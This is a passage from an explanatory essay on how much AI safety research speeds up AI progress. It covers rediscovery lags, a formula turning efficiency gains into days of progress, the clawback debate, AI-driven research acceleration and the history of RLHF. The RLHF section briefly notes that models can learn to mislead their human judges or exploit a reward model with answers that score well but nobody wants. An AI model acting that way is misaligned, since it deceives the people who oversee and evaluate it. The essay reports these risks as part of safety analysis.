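Safety research is a partial exception to the secrecy. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. They compared five leading AI companies with six American universities and found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. The laboratories' published work may be a poor guide to what they know, because a company has commercial reasons to publish how it tests its models and to keep secret a cheaper way of training them.

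When leading laboratories are more secretive, each has a larger private stock of methods, some of which outsiders later rediscover without knowing it. In the earlier calculation, this raises the probability that at least one laboratory already has a given technique. It also lowers the probability that all of them do, because the laboratories hide their methods from one another too. Fewer safety papers would then advance the frontier, and more would help one leading laboratory catch up with another.

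A safety researcher can get indirect evidence of whether a laboratory already has a paper's method by trying it on the best models available to the public. If a prompting method adds two points to a small model's score but nothing to a frontier model's, the frontier model's developer may already have obtained the same gain in training. This is weak evidence, because the larger model may not need the help, and the test doesn't work for methods that change how a model is trained. Asking people who work at the laboratories is more direct, but they usually can't discuss unpublished methods, and a researcher who hopes to publish may be too ready to accept a vague assurance that the idea is old.

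### Research done inside a leading laboratory

When a leading laboratory writes a safety paper, it has the technique before the paper appears, but the work may still have advanced the frontier. Suppose the university team's honesty method had instead come from a safety team at OpenAI, and nobody else had thought of it. OpenAI could have used the method as soon as it worked. If the method improved the company's best model, the frontier would have advanced then, perhaps months before the paper. Publication could only have helped other developers, who might be distant followers or close rivals.

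A university team's discovery usually doesn't affect the frontier until a leading laboratory hears of it, most likely through publication. The team can therefore finish the research and measure the side effects before deciding whether to publish. Showing the result privately to one laboratory would keep the method from everyone else, but it can advance the frontier just as publication can.

A safety team inside a leading laboratory has less control once the research is done. Withholding the paper would stop rivals from copying the method, but the team's own employer would still have the gain. Anthropic's redactions from METR's study, for example, may have kept useful details from competitors but did nothing to slow Anthropic. A team worried about advancing the frontier therefore has to consider this before it starts the project, or at least before it hands the method to the people who train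 the company's main models.

Some of what a laboratory's safety team discovers never reaches its products. The people who train the main models may not have heard of the method, may distrust results from small experiments or may have no computing power to spare. An idea can also be familiar inside a company well before it becomes important, as OpenAI's early discussions of chain-of-thought prompting show. But a safety team that works beside the people who build the models can get its methods into frontier systems much more easily than a university can. The claim that the leaders already have a technique is therefore least reassuring when applied to research by their own safety staff, because that research may be why they have it.

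## How can a capability gain be converted into days or weeks of faster progress?

The importance of a 10 per cent gain in training efficiency depends on whether it brings powerful AI forward by an hour or by a year. *Calendar-time acceleration* is how much sooner a given level of AI capability arrives because of a piece of work. Nobody seems to have measured it for an individual safety paper, but a rough estimate needs only the size of the gain, how fast the frontier is already moving and the rediscovery lag, which is how long others would have taken to find the same improvement.

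### A simple model

The model that follows is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that the leading developers' effective compute grows by a factor of G every year. A new method that raises efficiency by a share d multiplies their effective compute by 1 + d. Without the method, they would have reached the same level after waiting τ years, where G^τ = 1 + d. Solving for τ gives

τ = ln(1 + d) / ln G.

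Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, which is a common estimate, G is 5 × 3 = 15. Effective compute grows by about 0.74 per cent a day at that rate, so a 10 per cent gain equals 13 days of progress and a tenfold gain equals about 310 days.

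In the invented example of the university team, a two-point gain on a test was equivalent to 41 per cent more effective compute. If that held for the largest models, and no leading laboratory had the method, it would advance the frontier by about 47 days. A method that raises efficiency by 4 per cent would advance it by about five days.

If safety researchers speed up progress by 1 per cent for a year, the frontier ends the year 3.65 days ahead of where it would have been. Under Christiano's informal limit of 1 per cent, the whole field therefore adds less than four days of progress a year, and a single 10 per cent gain at the frontier would equal more than three years of progress added at that limit. If he is right, either safety papers very rarely give the leaders a gain this large, or most of the acceleration disappears because the leaders would soon have found the method themselves.

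### How fast effective compute grows

Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve differ widely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list estimates of threefold a year for pre-training (the long first stage of a language model's training) and 3.5-fold for the whole development process, for which a more recent estimate is tenfold. They also list a pre-training estimate of 2.5-fold a year for frontier models and 1.5-fold for small ones. They warn that estimates of the compute used to train models since 2024 are uncertain.

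*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost of running freely downloadable models that reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen 3.2-fold a year (90 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold.

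*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates algorithmic progress at about sixfold. Using results from 38 benchmarks, the paper estimates from three families of Llama models how much capability rises with training compute when the algorithms and data stay the same. It then attributes to algorithms the frontier improvement that growth in compute can't explain.

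Their result depends heavily on which model family they used. Llama 2 implied fourfold yearly progress and Llama 3.1 implied twentyfold, because extra compute helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the progress was attributed to algorithms. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The table shows how this affects the conversion when training compute grows fivefold a year.

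| Yearly improvement in algorithms | G | Value of a 10% gain | Value of a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1-fold) | 5 | 22 days | 522 days |
| 2.5-fold | 12.5 | 14 days | 333 days |
| 3-fold | 15 | 13 days | 310 days |
| 6-fold | 30 | 10 days | 247 days |
| 10-fold | 50 | 9 days | 215 days |
| 50-fold | 250 | 6 days | 152 days |

The estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of 50, but the value of a 10 per cent gain changes by a factor of only about 3.5, because the formula uses the logarithm of G. An error in the size of the gain usually matters more. Mistaking a 2 per cent gain for a 20 per cent gain overstates the acceleration about ninefold.

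A capability gain can also be converted into days without separating algorithms from compute, by dividing it by the frontier's yearly gain. In the data from Ho and colleagues, the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and a 10 per cent rise in effective compute adds about 0.016 units. That rise is worth 11 days of progress, or between 8 and 13 days depending on the Llama family. Similarly, if the frontier gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a method that adds one point to the best model is worth 26 days.

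The number of days a gain is worth also depends on how fast compute grows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines cheaper hardware, rising investment and better algorithms into growth of about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. At that rate, a 10 per cent gain is worth 15 days. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute. In its data, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. If chips or money ran short and compute stopped growing, but algorithms still improved threefold a year, the same 10 per cent gain would be worth 32 days. If AI systems start to speed up AI research considerably, G will rise and each gain will be worth fewer days.

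### When the leaders would have found it anyway

The formula so far assumes that nobody else would have found the method. Let T be the rediscovery lag. The leaders have the gain from the day of publication with the paper, and from time T without it. In this model, their effective compute after T is the same either way, so a paper can bring forward only the capability levels they reach before T.

Suppose there is some dangerous level of capability, such as the ability to do AI research without human help, and that with the paper it arrives a time s after publication. The paper brings that level forward by the smaller of

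τ and max(0, T − s).

The second quantity is a limit because, without the paper, the leaders would reach the level by time T at the latest, when they find the method and catch up with where the paper would have put them. The table gives examples with G = 15.

| Rediscovery lag T | Time until the dangerous level, s | 10% gain | Tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the leaders already have it) | any | 0 days | 0 days |
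| 6 months | 2 years | 0 days | 0 days |
| 6 months | 3 months | 13 days | 91 days |
| 5 years | 2 years | 13 days | 310 days |

If the leaders would have found the method in six months and a capability level is two years away, they would have the improvement by then anyway. If the level is three months away, the 10 per cent gain brings it forward by the full 13 days. A tenfold gain would bring it forward by three months rather than ten, because the leaders would have had the method three months later anyway.

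The marginal view therefore weakens as the dangerous level comes nearer. If the level is ten years away, the leaders will have rediscovered nearly every technique by then, so only a paper with a very long lag can matter. An ordinary technique with an ordinary lag can also matter if the level is only a few months away.

To illustrate how large this change could be, suppose that rediscovery lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six months, so that short lags are common and long ones are rare. Only 2 per cent of methods would then have a lag of more than two years, while 61 per cent would have one of more than three months. A 10 per cent gain would bring forward a level two years away by about five hours on average, and a level three months away by about seven and a half days. The real distribution could look quite different, but unless nearly all lags are very short or very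 long, the expected acceleration will grow as s shrinks.

A published method can't speed up a leading laboratory's progress until the laboratory has tested it and trained a model with it. The figure of 13 days in the third row of the table is based on the assumption that the leaders adopt the method within three months. A prompting method might be in use within a week, but a change to pre-training may have to wait for the next large training run.

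Nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive. A researcher who expects them in one year and another who expects them in fifteen can agree on everything else about a paper and still disagree about whether its effect on capabilities matters. Different dangers may also arrive at different times, so the same paper could make one arrive sooner and have no effect on another.

### Measuring a gain in equivalent compute

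The formula needs a value for d, which safety papers seldom report. It can be calculated from the *compute-equivalent gain*, a measure that Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). To find this gain, a researcher tests a model with and without a technique, estimates how much training compute the unimproved model would have needed to match the improved one, and divides that by the compute used to train it. A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute. The compute-equivalent gain equals 1 + d in the formula.

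They applied the measure to techniques that developers use after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it choose among several answers. Most had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while any extra training typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. They relied on results in other papers rather than running their own experiments, and they have little confidence in any single figure.

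One estimate concerns a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many proposed solutions to a mathematics problem. Researchers had trained one verifier on whether final answers were right and another on human judgements of each reasoning step. Using the second verifier instead of the first raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model with about 200 times the pre-training compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about eight.

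At G = 15, an eightfold gain equals about 280 days of progress, but only on mathematics problems. It would speed up progress less if the leading developers already had a similar technique.

Davidson and colleagues' figures for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, vary widely with the test used. When people rated how well the model followed instructions, the gain was more than 3,900, which the formula converts to more than three years. On a few language benchmarks the gain was more than 130, or more than 21 months, and on many others there was no gain, or zero days. Davidson and colleagues consider the highest figure too optimistic, because the model was trained to do well on exactly the ratings that produced it.

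They give other reasons why such figures may be too high. Researchers may report the benchmarks on which their technique does best. The larger models in a comparison may have been trained on too little data for their size, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is. On some tests extra compute barely helps, so even a modest improvement appears equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. When they recalculated the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting with newer models, they found smaller gains.

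A compute-equivalent gain can also depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore express the gain as a function of training compute instead of a single number. They found that the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, was about 8 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolate that it was about 77 times as efficient at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. A team that tested such an idea only on small models would have calculated 280 days of progress from the 8-fold gain, instead of about 585 days from the 77-fold gain.

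This was unusual. Most other changes they tested, such as new ways to normalise data inside the model, helped small and larger models about equally, though even their larger models were tiny by current standards. Most of these changes gave a gain of less than 1.5-fold, or at most 55 days of progress, and a few approached or exceeded twofold. These techniques became standard across the industry, so it would be surprising if a typical safety paper did better by accident. For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

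### Why the estimate can be too high or too low

When two methods fix the same weakness, a developer that already uses one gains little from the other. The model doesn't account for this overlap and counts every gain in full. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, training became 7.9 times as efficient, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. At G = 15, the combination is worth 279 days of progress, compared with 415 days for the separate gains added together.

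A benchmark score can also rise without training becoming more efficient. A model trained to give short, direct answers may score higher because the marking program can read them more easily. This would not improve the capabilities that matter for developers' next model, so even a carefully calculated compute-equivalent gain would be misleading. Results on several unrelated benchmarks would help show whether a gain is general.

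The model's most serious omission makes the estimate too low. In the model, a paper has no effect after the rediscovery lag, but in practice some of what people built on the method in the meantime remains. Better AI models may also speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that since the launch of coding agents, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9 per cent.

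That figure allows a guess at the lasting effect. A 10 per cent efficiency gain puts the frontier about half a point ahead, which would make research about 4 per cent more productive. Over a six-month rediscovery lag, this adds about eight days of algorithmic progress. Algorithms account for roughly 40 per cent of the growth in effective compute when G is 15, so the frontier ends up about three days ahead. It would then reach a level two years away about three days sooner, rather than zero, unless slower progress later cancelled some of the gain.

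The formula also leaves out investment, which can pay for chips and staff that remain after every competitor has copied the method. Informal estimates of how much ChatGPT accelerated AI are based mostly on the investment it attracted. This omission hardly matters for most safety papers, because they don't lead to well-known products.

### Do the claimed effects add up?

Christiano suggests checking estimates like these by making sure that the effects claimed for different contributions don't add up to more than the total progress. He thinks the most extreme worries about acceleration fail this check, because people attribute a large share of the pace of AI to one product launch, another large share to a particular paper, and more to each new group of researchers, until the shares add up to far more than the whole.

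The count by Strauss and colleagues averages roughly 220 safety papers a year, and their survey didn't cover the whole field. If each paper had given the leaders a separate 10 per cent gain, worth 13 days, the papers would have produced about 2,800 days of progress every 365 days.

The limit for algorithms is even tighter. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, that progress can include at most 11 separate gains of 10 per cent, because twelve would multiply to more than 3 (1.1¹² ≈ 3.14). The maximum is 18 for sixfold progress and 41 for fiftyfold. Those gains have to include everything the laboratories' own capabilities researchers discover, so a safety paper that gave the leaders a lasting 10 per cent gain would be among the most important results of its year.

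Christiano's limit of 1 per cent is less than four days a year, which divided among 220 papers is an average of at most 24 minutes each. Gains are so uneven that the average is a poor guide to any particular paper. One paper could account for three of those days while most of the others contributed nothing. The check can therefore show that most claims of large effects must be wrong, but not which ones.

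The check is also less strict than it sounds. Christiano acknowledged, in a discussion with a critic, that the variances of independent influences add up, not the sizes of their effects. Suppose a hundred independent factors each push AI investment up or down by $10 billion. Some pushes cancel others, so the total typically varies by about $100 billion rather than $1 trillion. Each factor's effect can then be a tenth of the typical variation in the total, rather than a hundredth.

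Contributions can also depend on one another. If an advance needs both one team's new training method and another team's new dataset, each team can truthfully say that the advance wouldn't have happened without it, so their claims add up to 200 per cent of the advance. Rediscovery makes the total too low. When two teams find the same method in the same month, removing either paper changes almost nothing, so their claims add up to much less than the actual gain.

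## Do small accelerations add up or get cancelled later?

A capability gain worth two weeks when published may eventually bring dangerous AI forward by more or less than that. It could lead to further gains and grow to two months. It could also shrink, if other developers would have made the same improvement later and progress slows at that point because it has already been made. Conjecture expects early gains to grow, and Christiano expects many of them to shrink.

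### Two accounts of an early push

Conjecture argues that progress often follows an S-curve, in which capability rises exponentially while researchers exploit a promising direction, then levels off once they have exhausted it. Its hypothetical graph marks the point where someone deploys the first "lethal" AI, which is the deadline for solving alignment. On this graph, raising the curve slightly near its start brings that point closer, and Conjecture concludes that a slight increase in progress now can bring catastrophe "significantly earlier".

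Christiano's account depends on *overhang*, capability that existing resources would allow but nobody has yet achieved. In 2023 he applied the idea to language model agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models, and he reasoned that if they were investing only millions in agents, a small extra investment in agents could improve AI a great deal. As agents became more valuable, companies would invest more in them and quickly make all the easy improvements. Anyone who made one of those improvements in 2023 would therefore leave fewer to be made later.

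He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later. The *clawback* is the share of an early acceleration that later slowness cancels, so he guessed a clawback of 0.5, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He reasoned similarly about spending on chips. If laboratories buy every available chip today, they can train larger models next year, but the next increase must wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories.

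Conjecture replies that there is no clear distinction between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability. It argues that each advance carries a higher risk of catastrophe than the last, and that nobody knows which capabilities are safe with which model. This doesn't contradict Christiano's estimate of how much of the speedup is cancelled later, because he agrees that removing an overhang speeds up AI at first.

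### When a head start lasts, shrinks or grows

An example with invented numbers shows what each side has to assume. Suppose a safety method raises the leaders' effective compute by 25 per cent, which equals 30 days of progress if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Suppose also that the dangerous level of capability is two years away and that nobody else would have found the method before then.

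If growth continues at the same rate, the leaders reach every later level of effective compute 30 days sooner. On a graph the two curves spread apart, because the gap stays at 25 per cent of a growing total. After two years the gap is 225 times as large as at the start, but the head start is still 30 days.

Accelerating growth doesn't change this by itself. If the pace of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, the method puts developers where they would have been in 30 days, and everything afterwards happens 30 days sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe three patterns of growth with the number of researchers and compute held fixed: progress that fizzles out, steady exponential growth and self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, a one-off gain would be worth a fixed number of days under all three, so a curve that looks exponential is not enough to support Conjecture's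 conclusion.

The head start changes when research effort changes for other reasons. Developers can make each improvement only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that the field has already made. In the present example, the safety method saves developers 30 days of work at today's level of effort. If outside investors double the field's effort before AI reaches the dangerous level, developers could by then do the same work in 15 days, so the head start shrinks to 15 days.

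The head start can also grow. Suppose the method makes products more attractive, and the extra revenue pays for 2 per cent more research effort over the next two years. The remaining 700 of the original 730 days of work take 686 days at the faster pace, so the method saves 44 days instead of 30.

| Research effort before the dangerous level arrives | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 30 days |
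| Doubles entirely because AI gets better at research | 30 days |
| Doubles, with outside money and better AI contributing equally | 21 days |
| Doubles entirely because of outside money | 15 days |
| Quadruples entirely because of outside money | 7.5 days |
| Rises 2 per cent because of the method itself | 44 days |

Christiano's argument therefore holds only if effort on the same improvements grows for reasons unrelated to the early gain, and does so before the dangerous level arrives. If that level is three months away, investment has little time to double, and almost none of the early acceleration is cancelled. Conjecture's argument depends on the gain attracting money, chips or people that the field would not otherwise have had.

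The flat top of the S-curve gives Conjecture another argument. If a research direction is nearly exhausted and the frontier is advancing at a quarter of its earlier pace, an improvement that nobody else would have found is worth four times as many days of progress as before. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* points out that accelerating growth is always only one part of an S-curve, so the value of an early speedup depends on where on the curve the danger lies.

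The table assumes that doubling research effort doubles the pace. With the exponent of 0.3 that fits Christiano's informal estimates for the whole field, doubling effort raises the pace by only 23 per cent. The method would then save 24 days, a clawback of about a fifth. Effort would have to grow tenfold to claw back half, which is a lot for the whole field but quite possible for a neglected area. If spending on agents rose from millions of dollars to billions, the same exponent would give a clawback of 0.87, near the top of Christiano's range.

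Observing that AI progress is speeding up doesn't settle the dispute either. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can accelerate even when each improvement requires more work than the last, provided that research effort grows fast enough. The easy improvements Christiano describes could therefore be running out even while progress accelerates as Conjecture predicted.

### Why the clawback can't be positive for everything

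Christiano adds in a footnote that the average clawback over all forms of progress must be zero. Suppose every part of AI development, including software, chips, investment and the training of new researchers, were moved one day ahead. The world would be where it would otherwise have been tomorrow, and dangerous AI would arrive one day sooner, with none of the acceleration cancelled later.

If some kinds of progress have a positive clawback, others must have a negative one, meaning that their initial gain grows over time. Suppose software and hardware each account for half of AI progress. Moving only software forward by a day initially puts AI half a day ahead, and a clawback of 0.5 later reduces that lead to a quarter of a day. Moving both forward by a day must save a full day, so hardware must account for the other three-quarters. Hardware's initial half-day gain therefore grows by half,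 which is a clawback of −0.5.

Christiano expects the clawback to be positive in areas with little investment, because they can expand easily later, and negative in areas with heavy investment. He thinks it is probably positive for all software progress and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of compute. His point about laboratories buying up existing chips is consistent with this, because those purchases don't increase the number of chips the world can make.

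This is mildly reassuring for a safety paper, since its direct side effect is on software. The indirect effect could be worse. Cunningham and colleagues think individual companies are already in a loop where better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop through AI research. A technique that leads to a popular product could therefore lose much of the head start it gave in software but lead to a larger one in chips.

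### Is a day later worth more than a day now?

With a clawback of 0.5, the early push still brings dangerous AI forward by half a day. Christiano's argument that this might do no harm also depends on what people do with the time. He guesses that an extra day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, and in many cases much more.

If c is the clawback and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the push costs one day now and returns c days later, for a net value of

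cv − 1.

With his guesses of c = 0.5 and v = 2, the result is zero. If v stays at 2, a clawback of 0.9 gives a gain of 0.8 days, in units of today's time, and a clawback of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.6 days. If no time is clawed back, the loss is a full day, however valuable later time is.

He gives two reasons for valuing later time more. First, safety researchers will be able to study real failures in systems closer to the ones that worry them, and he expects many more people to be doing this work. Second, governments seem to respond mainly to what AI can already do. In 2023 he thought one extra day for making policy was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of an extra day to double several more times.

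A third possible reason doesn't help, because Christiano thinks its two effects cancel. AI systems will eventually do much of the safety research, which makes a later day more productive, but they will also do much of the capabilities research, which makes a later day harder to regain.

He tentatively guessed that better agents were good for safety on balance, partly because people can inspect the steps an agent takes, but he would have hesitated to speed up their development deliberately. He thought that accelerating AI in general was harmful by 2023, though less so than many people supposed.

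However, people may waste the later time. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, doubts that AI companies will handle the risks safely and responsibly by default. If companies spend the extra days racing one another, v could be below 1, and then even a clawback of 0.9 would leave a loss. Christiano considered a related objection, that altruists do most of the useful policy research and would do it however advanced AI was. He didn't find this plausible, because the quantity and quality of such research had risen as AI improved.

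There is some evidence that governments respond to AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the Trump administration reacted to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, despite its earlier hands-off approach. But governments can react without using the time well, and the same paper warns that regulators, courts and legislatures might fail to keep up if AI accelerates. Christiano's factor of two is as much a guess about institutions as about technology, and it is probably the weaker half of his argument.

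### Did the overhang in agents disappear?

As Christiano expected, investment in agents has grown, and they are no longer neglected relative to billion-dollar models. Anthropic launched Claude Code, a programming agent, in February 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

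Yet three years after Christiano wrote, developers still don't seem to have used up the overhang. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, describes a system called ELITE that modifies the software around a model, such as its tools and memory. ELITE raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent without changing the model itself.

A single benchmark score could overstate the overhang, because a system can adapt to the test. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard for its own experiments, requiring a single run to produce several successive improvements, at a fixed cost, that still help on tasks the system didn't use to select them.

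By 2025 researchers disagreed about how much better prompts and surrounding software could still improve a model's performance. Some thought that companies had extracted most of the easily available capability by training models on tasks with checkable answers, so elaborate software around a model added little. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4 scored 67 per cent on an older programming test with only a command line and 74 per cent with more help. Others thought that an hour spent improving prompts still produced very large gains, and that evaluators consistently underestimated what models could do.

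Both could be right, because each new model adds to the overhang. It comes with uses that nobody has explored, so developers can exhaust the easy improvements for one model and find more in the next. Reasoning models also showed that extracting some of the untapped capability required changes in training, not just better agent software.

Progress has sped up as investment in agents has grown, so the slowdown that a clawback implies isn't visible either. This doesn't refute Christiano, who claimed only that later progress would be slower than it would have been without the early work. Progress in 2026 might have been faster still if nobody had worked on agents in 2023, but nobody can observe that alternative, so his figure of 0.5 is still a guess.

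### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

In March 2025 Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that if AI automates AI research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. Cunningham and colleagues tried in September 2026 to measure how close the field was. They asked whether better AI would keep accelerating AI progress even if companies added no more people or compute. The answer depends on

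r × e × 6.5,

where r is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, e is the extra research effort that results from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 reflects how much better algorithms raise the index. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so r is 1 and e must be at least 15 per cent to reach the threshold. They estimate e at 9 per cent, based on reports from Anthropic staff that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points. A gain of 9 per cent per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. This makes the product about 0.6, well below the threshold. The staff probably overestimated their productivity, which would make the true value of e lower, but Cunningham and colleagues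 also think e has been rising.

The conclusion isn't robust. The same researchers list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still grows threefold, r rises to 2.1 and the product to about 1.2. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, is less sceptical. It separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of AI labour a given stock of chips can supply, and finds that both must grow fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of the simulations, ranging from none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress to 85 per cent of those with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of chips for training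 and experiments, which could stop an acceleration it predicts.

In its November study of Anthropic, METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the company's 1.9-fold speed-up to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, study finds*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year. But it concluded that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

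Zinner (2026) reports in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that METR's team wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and that the team was much less certain about what caused the acceleration than about the acceleration itself. Outsiders also can't check the attribution to AI because of Anthropic's redactions. Salvaggio (2026) adds in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the study and was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

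If the figure is right, AI must be speeding up research by more than it speeds up overall progress. Linch explains that AI assistance doesn't directly provide more chips, and that research has steep diminishing returns. For example, if algorithms account for 40 per cent of the growth in effective compute and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of overall progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He inferred this from an eightfold rise in the code they merged each day, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

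AI research can also speed up without the speedup sustaining itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that AI able to develop its own successor without human help isn't inevitable. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, because adding agents and compute to a problem produces more repetition and waste.

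Even partial feedback weakens Christiano's case for a large clawback. In the worked example, doubling research effort cuts the head start from 30 days to 15 if the increase comes from outside money, but leaves it at 30 if the increase comes from better AI. In 2023, nearly all the expected growth in research effort was from outside money. If METR is right about Anthropic, a good deal of it now comes from better AI, so a safety method that gives the leaders a real gain in 2026 will probably keep more of its head start than it would have in 2023.

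## How much did reinforcement learning from human feedback speed up AI?

Critics who think safety research speeds up AI often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to turn a language model into ChatGPT. People who wanted to make AI safer did much of the early work on RLHF, and ChatGPT's success then drew a lot of money into the industry. Christiano guesses that his own work on RLHF brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many safety researchers publish, guesses that ChatGPT brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and he attributes at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

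### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet. If a user types a question, such a model may continue with more questions instead of an answer. RLHF trains it further on people's judgements of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, with the help of about 40 contractors:

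1. The contractors wrote good answers to a sample of requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Researchers call this step supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and the contractors ranked between four and nine of them at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs.
3. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73 per cent of the time.
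4. The first model answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model makes the method practical because it can score far more answers than people could read. But it copies their judgement imperfectly, and a model trained hard against it may produce strange answers that score well but nobody would like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score, β ln(p/p₀), where p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave after step 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer becomes ten times as likely, the penalty is about 2.3β.

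OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

This last round of training used 60 units of computation, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that such training was more cost-effective than building larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done. OpenAI's alignment team had thus given the industry a commercial reason to adopt its method.

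InstructGPT's scores on standard tests of reading and translation fell at first, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. If RLHF sped up AI in this period, it probably did so by making models more useful and therefore more profitable, as Christiano argues, rather than by making them better at reasoning or research.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

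The basic idea is older than OpenAI's work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) list about a dozen earlier studies of learning from human ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to reduce the amount of human feedback required enough to make the approach practical for modern neural networks. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the program did, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

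Christiano cared more about language models. He recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in the deeper problems with this approach, such as models that learn to mislead their judges. He hoped a working example would change this. A first attempt with language models in 2017 wasn't promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. The team improved the method until it seemed ready for products, and some members began to apply it to OpenAI's products. Christiano left at the start of 2021.

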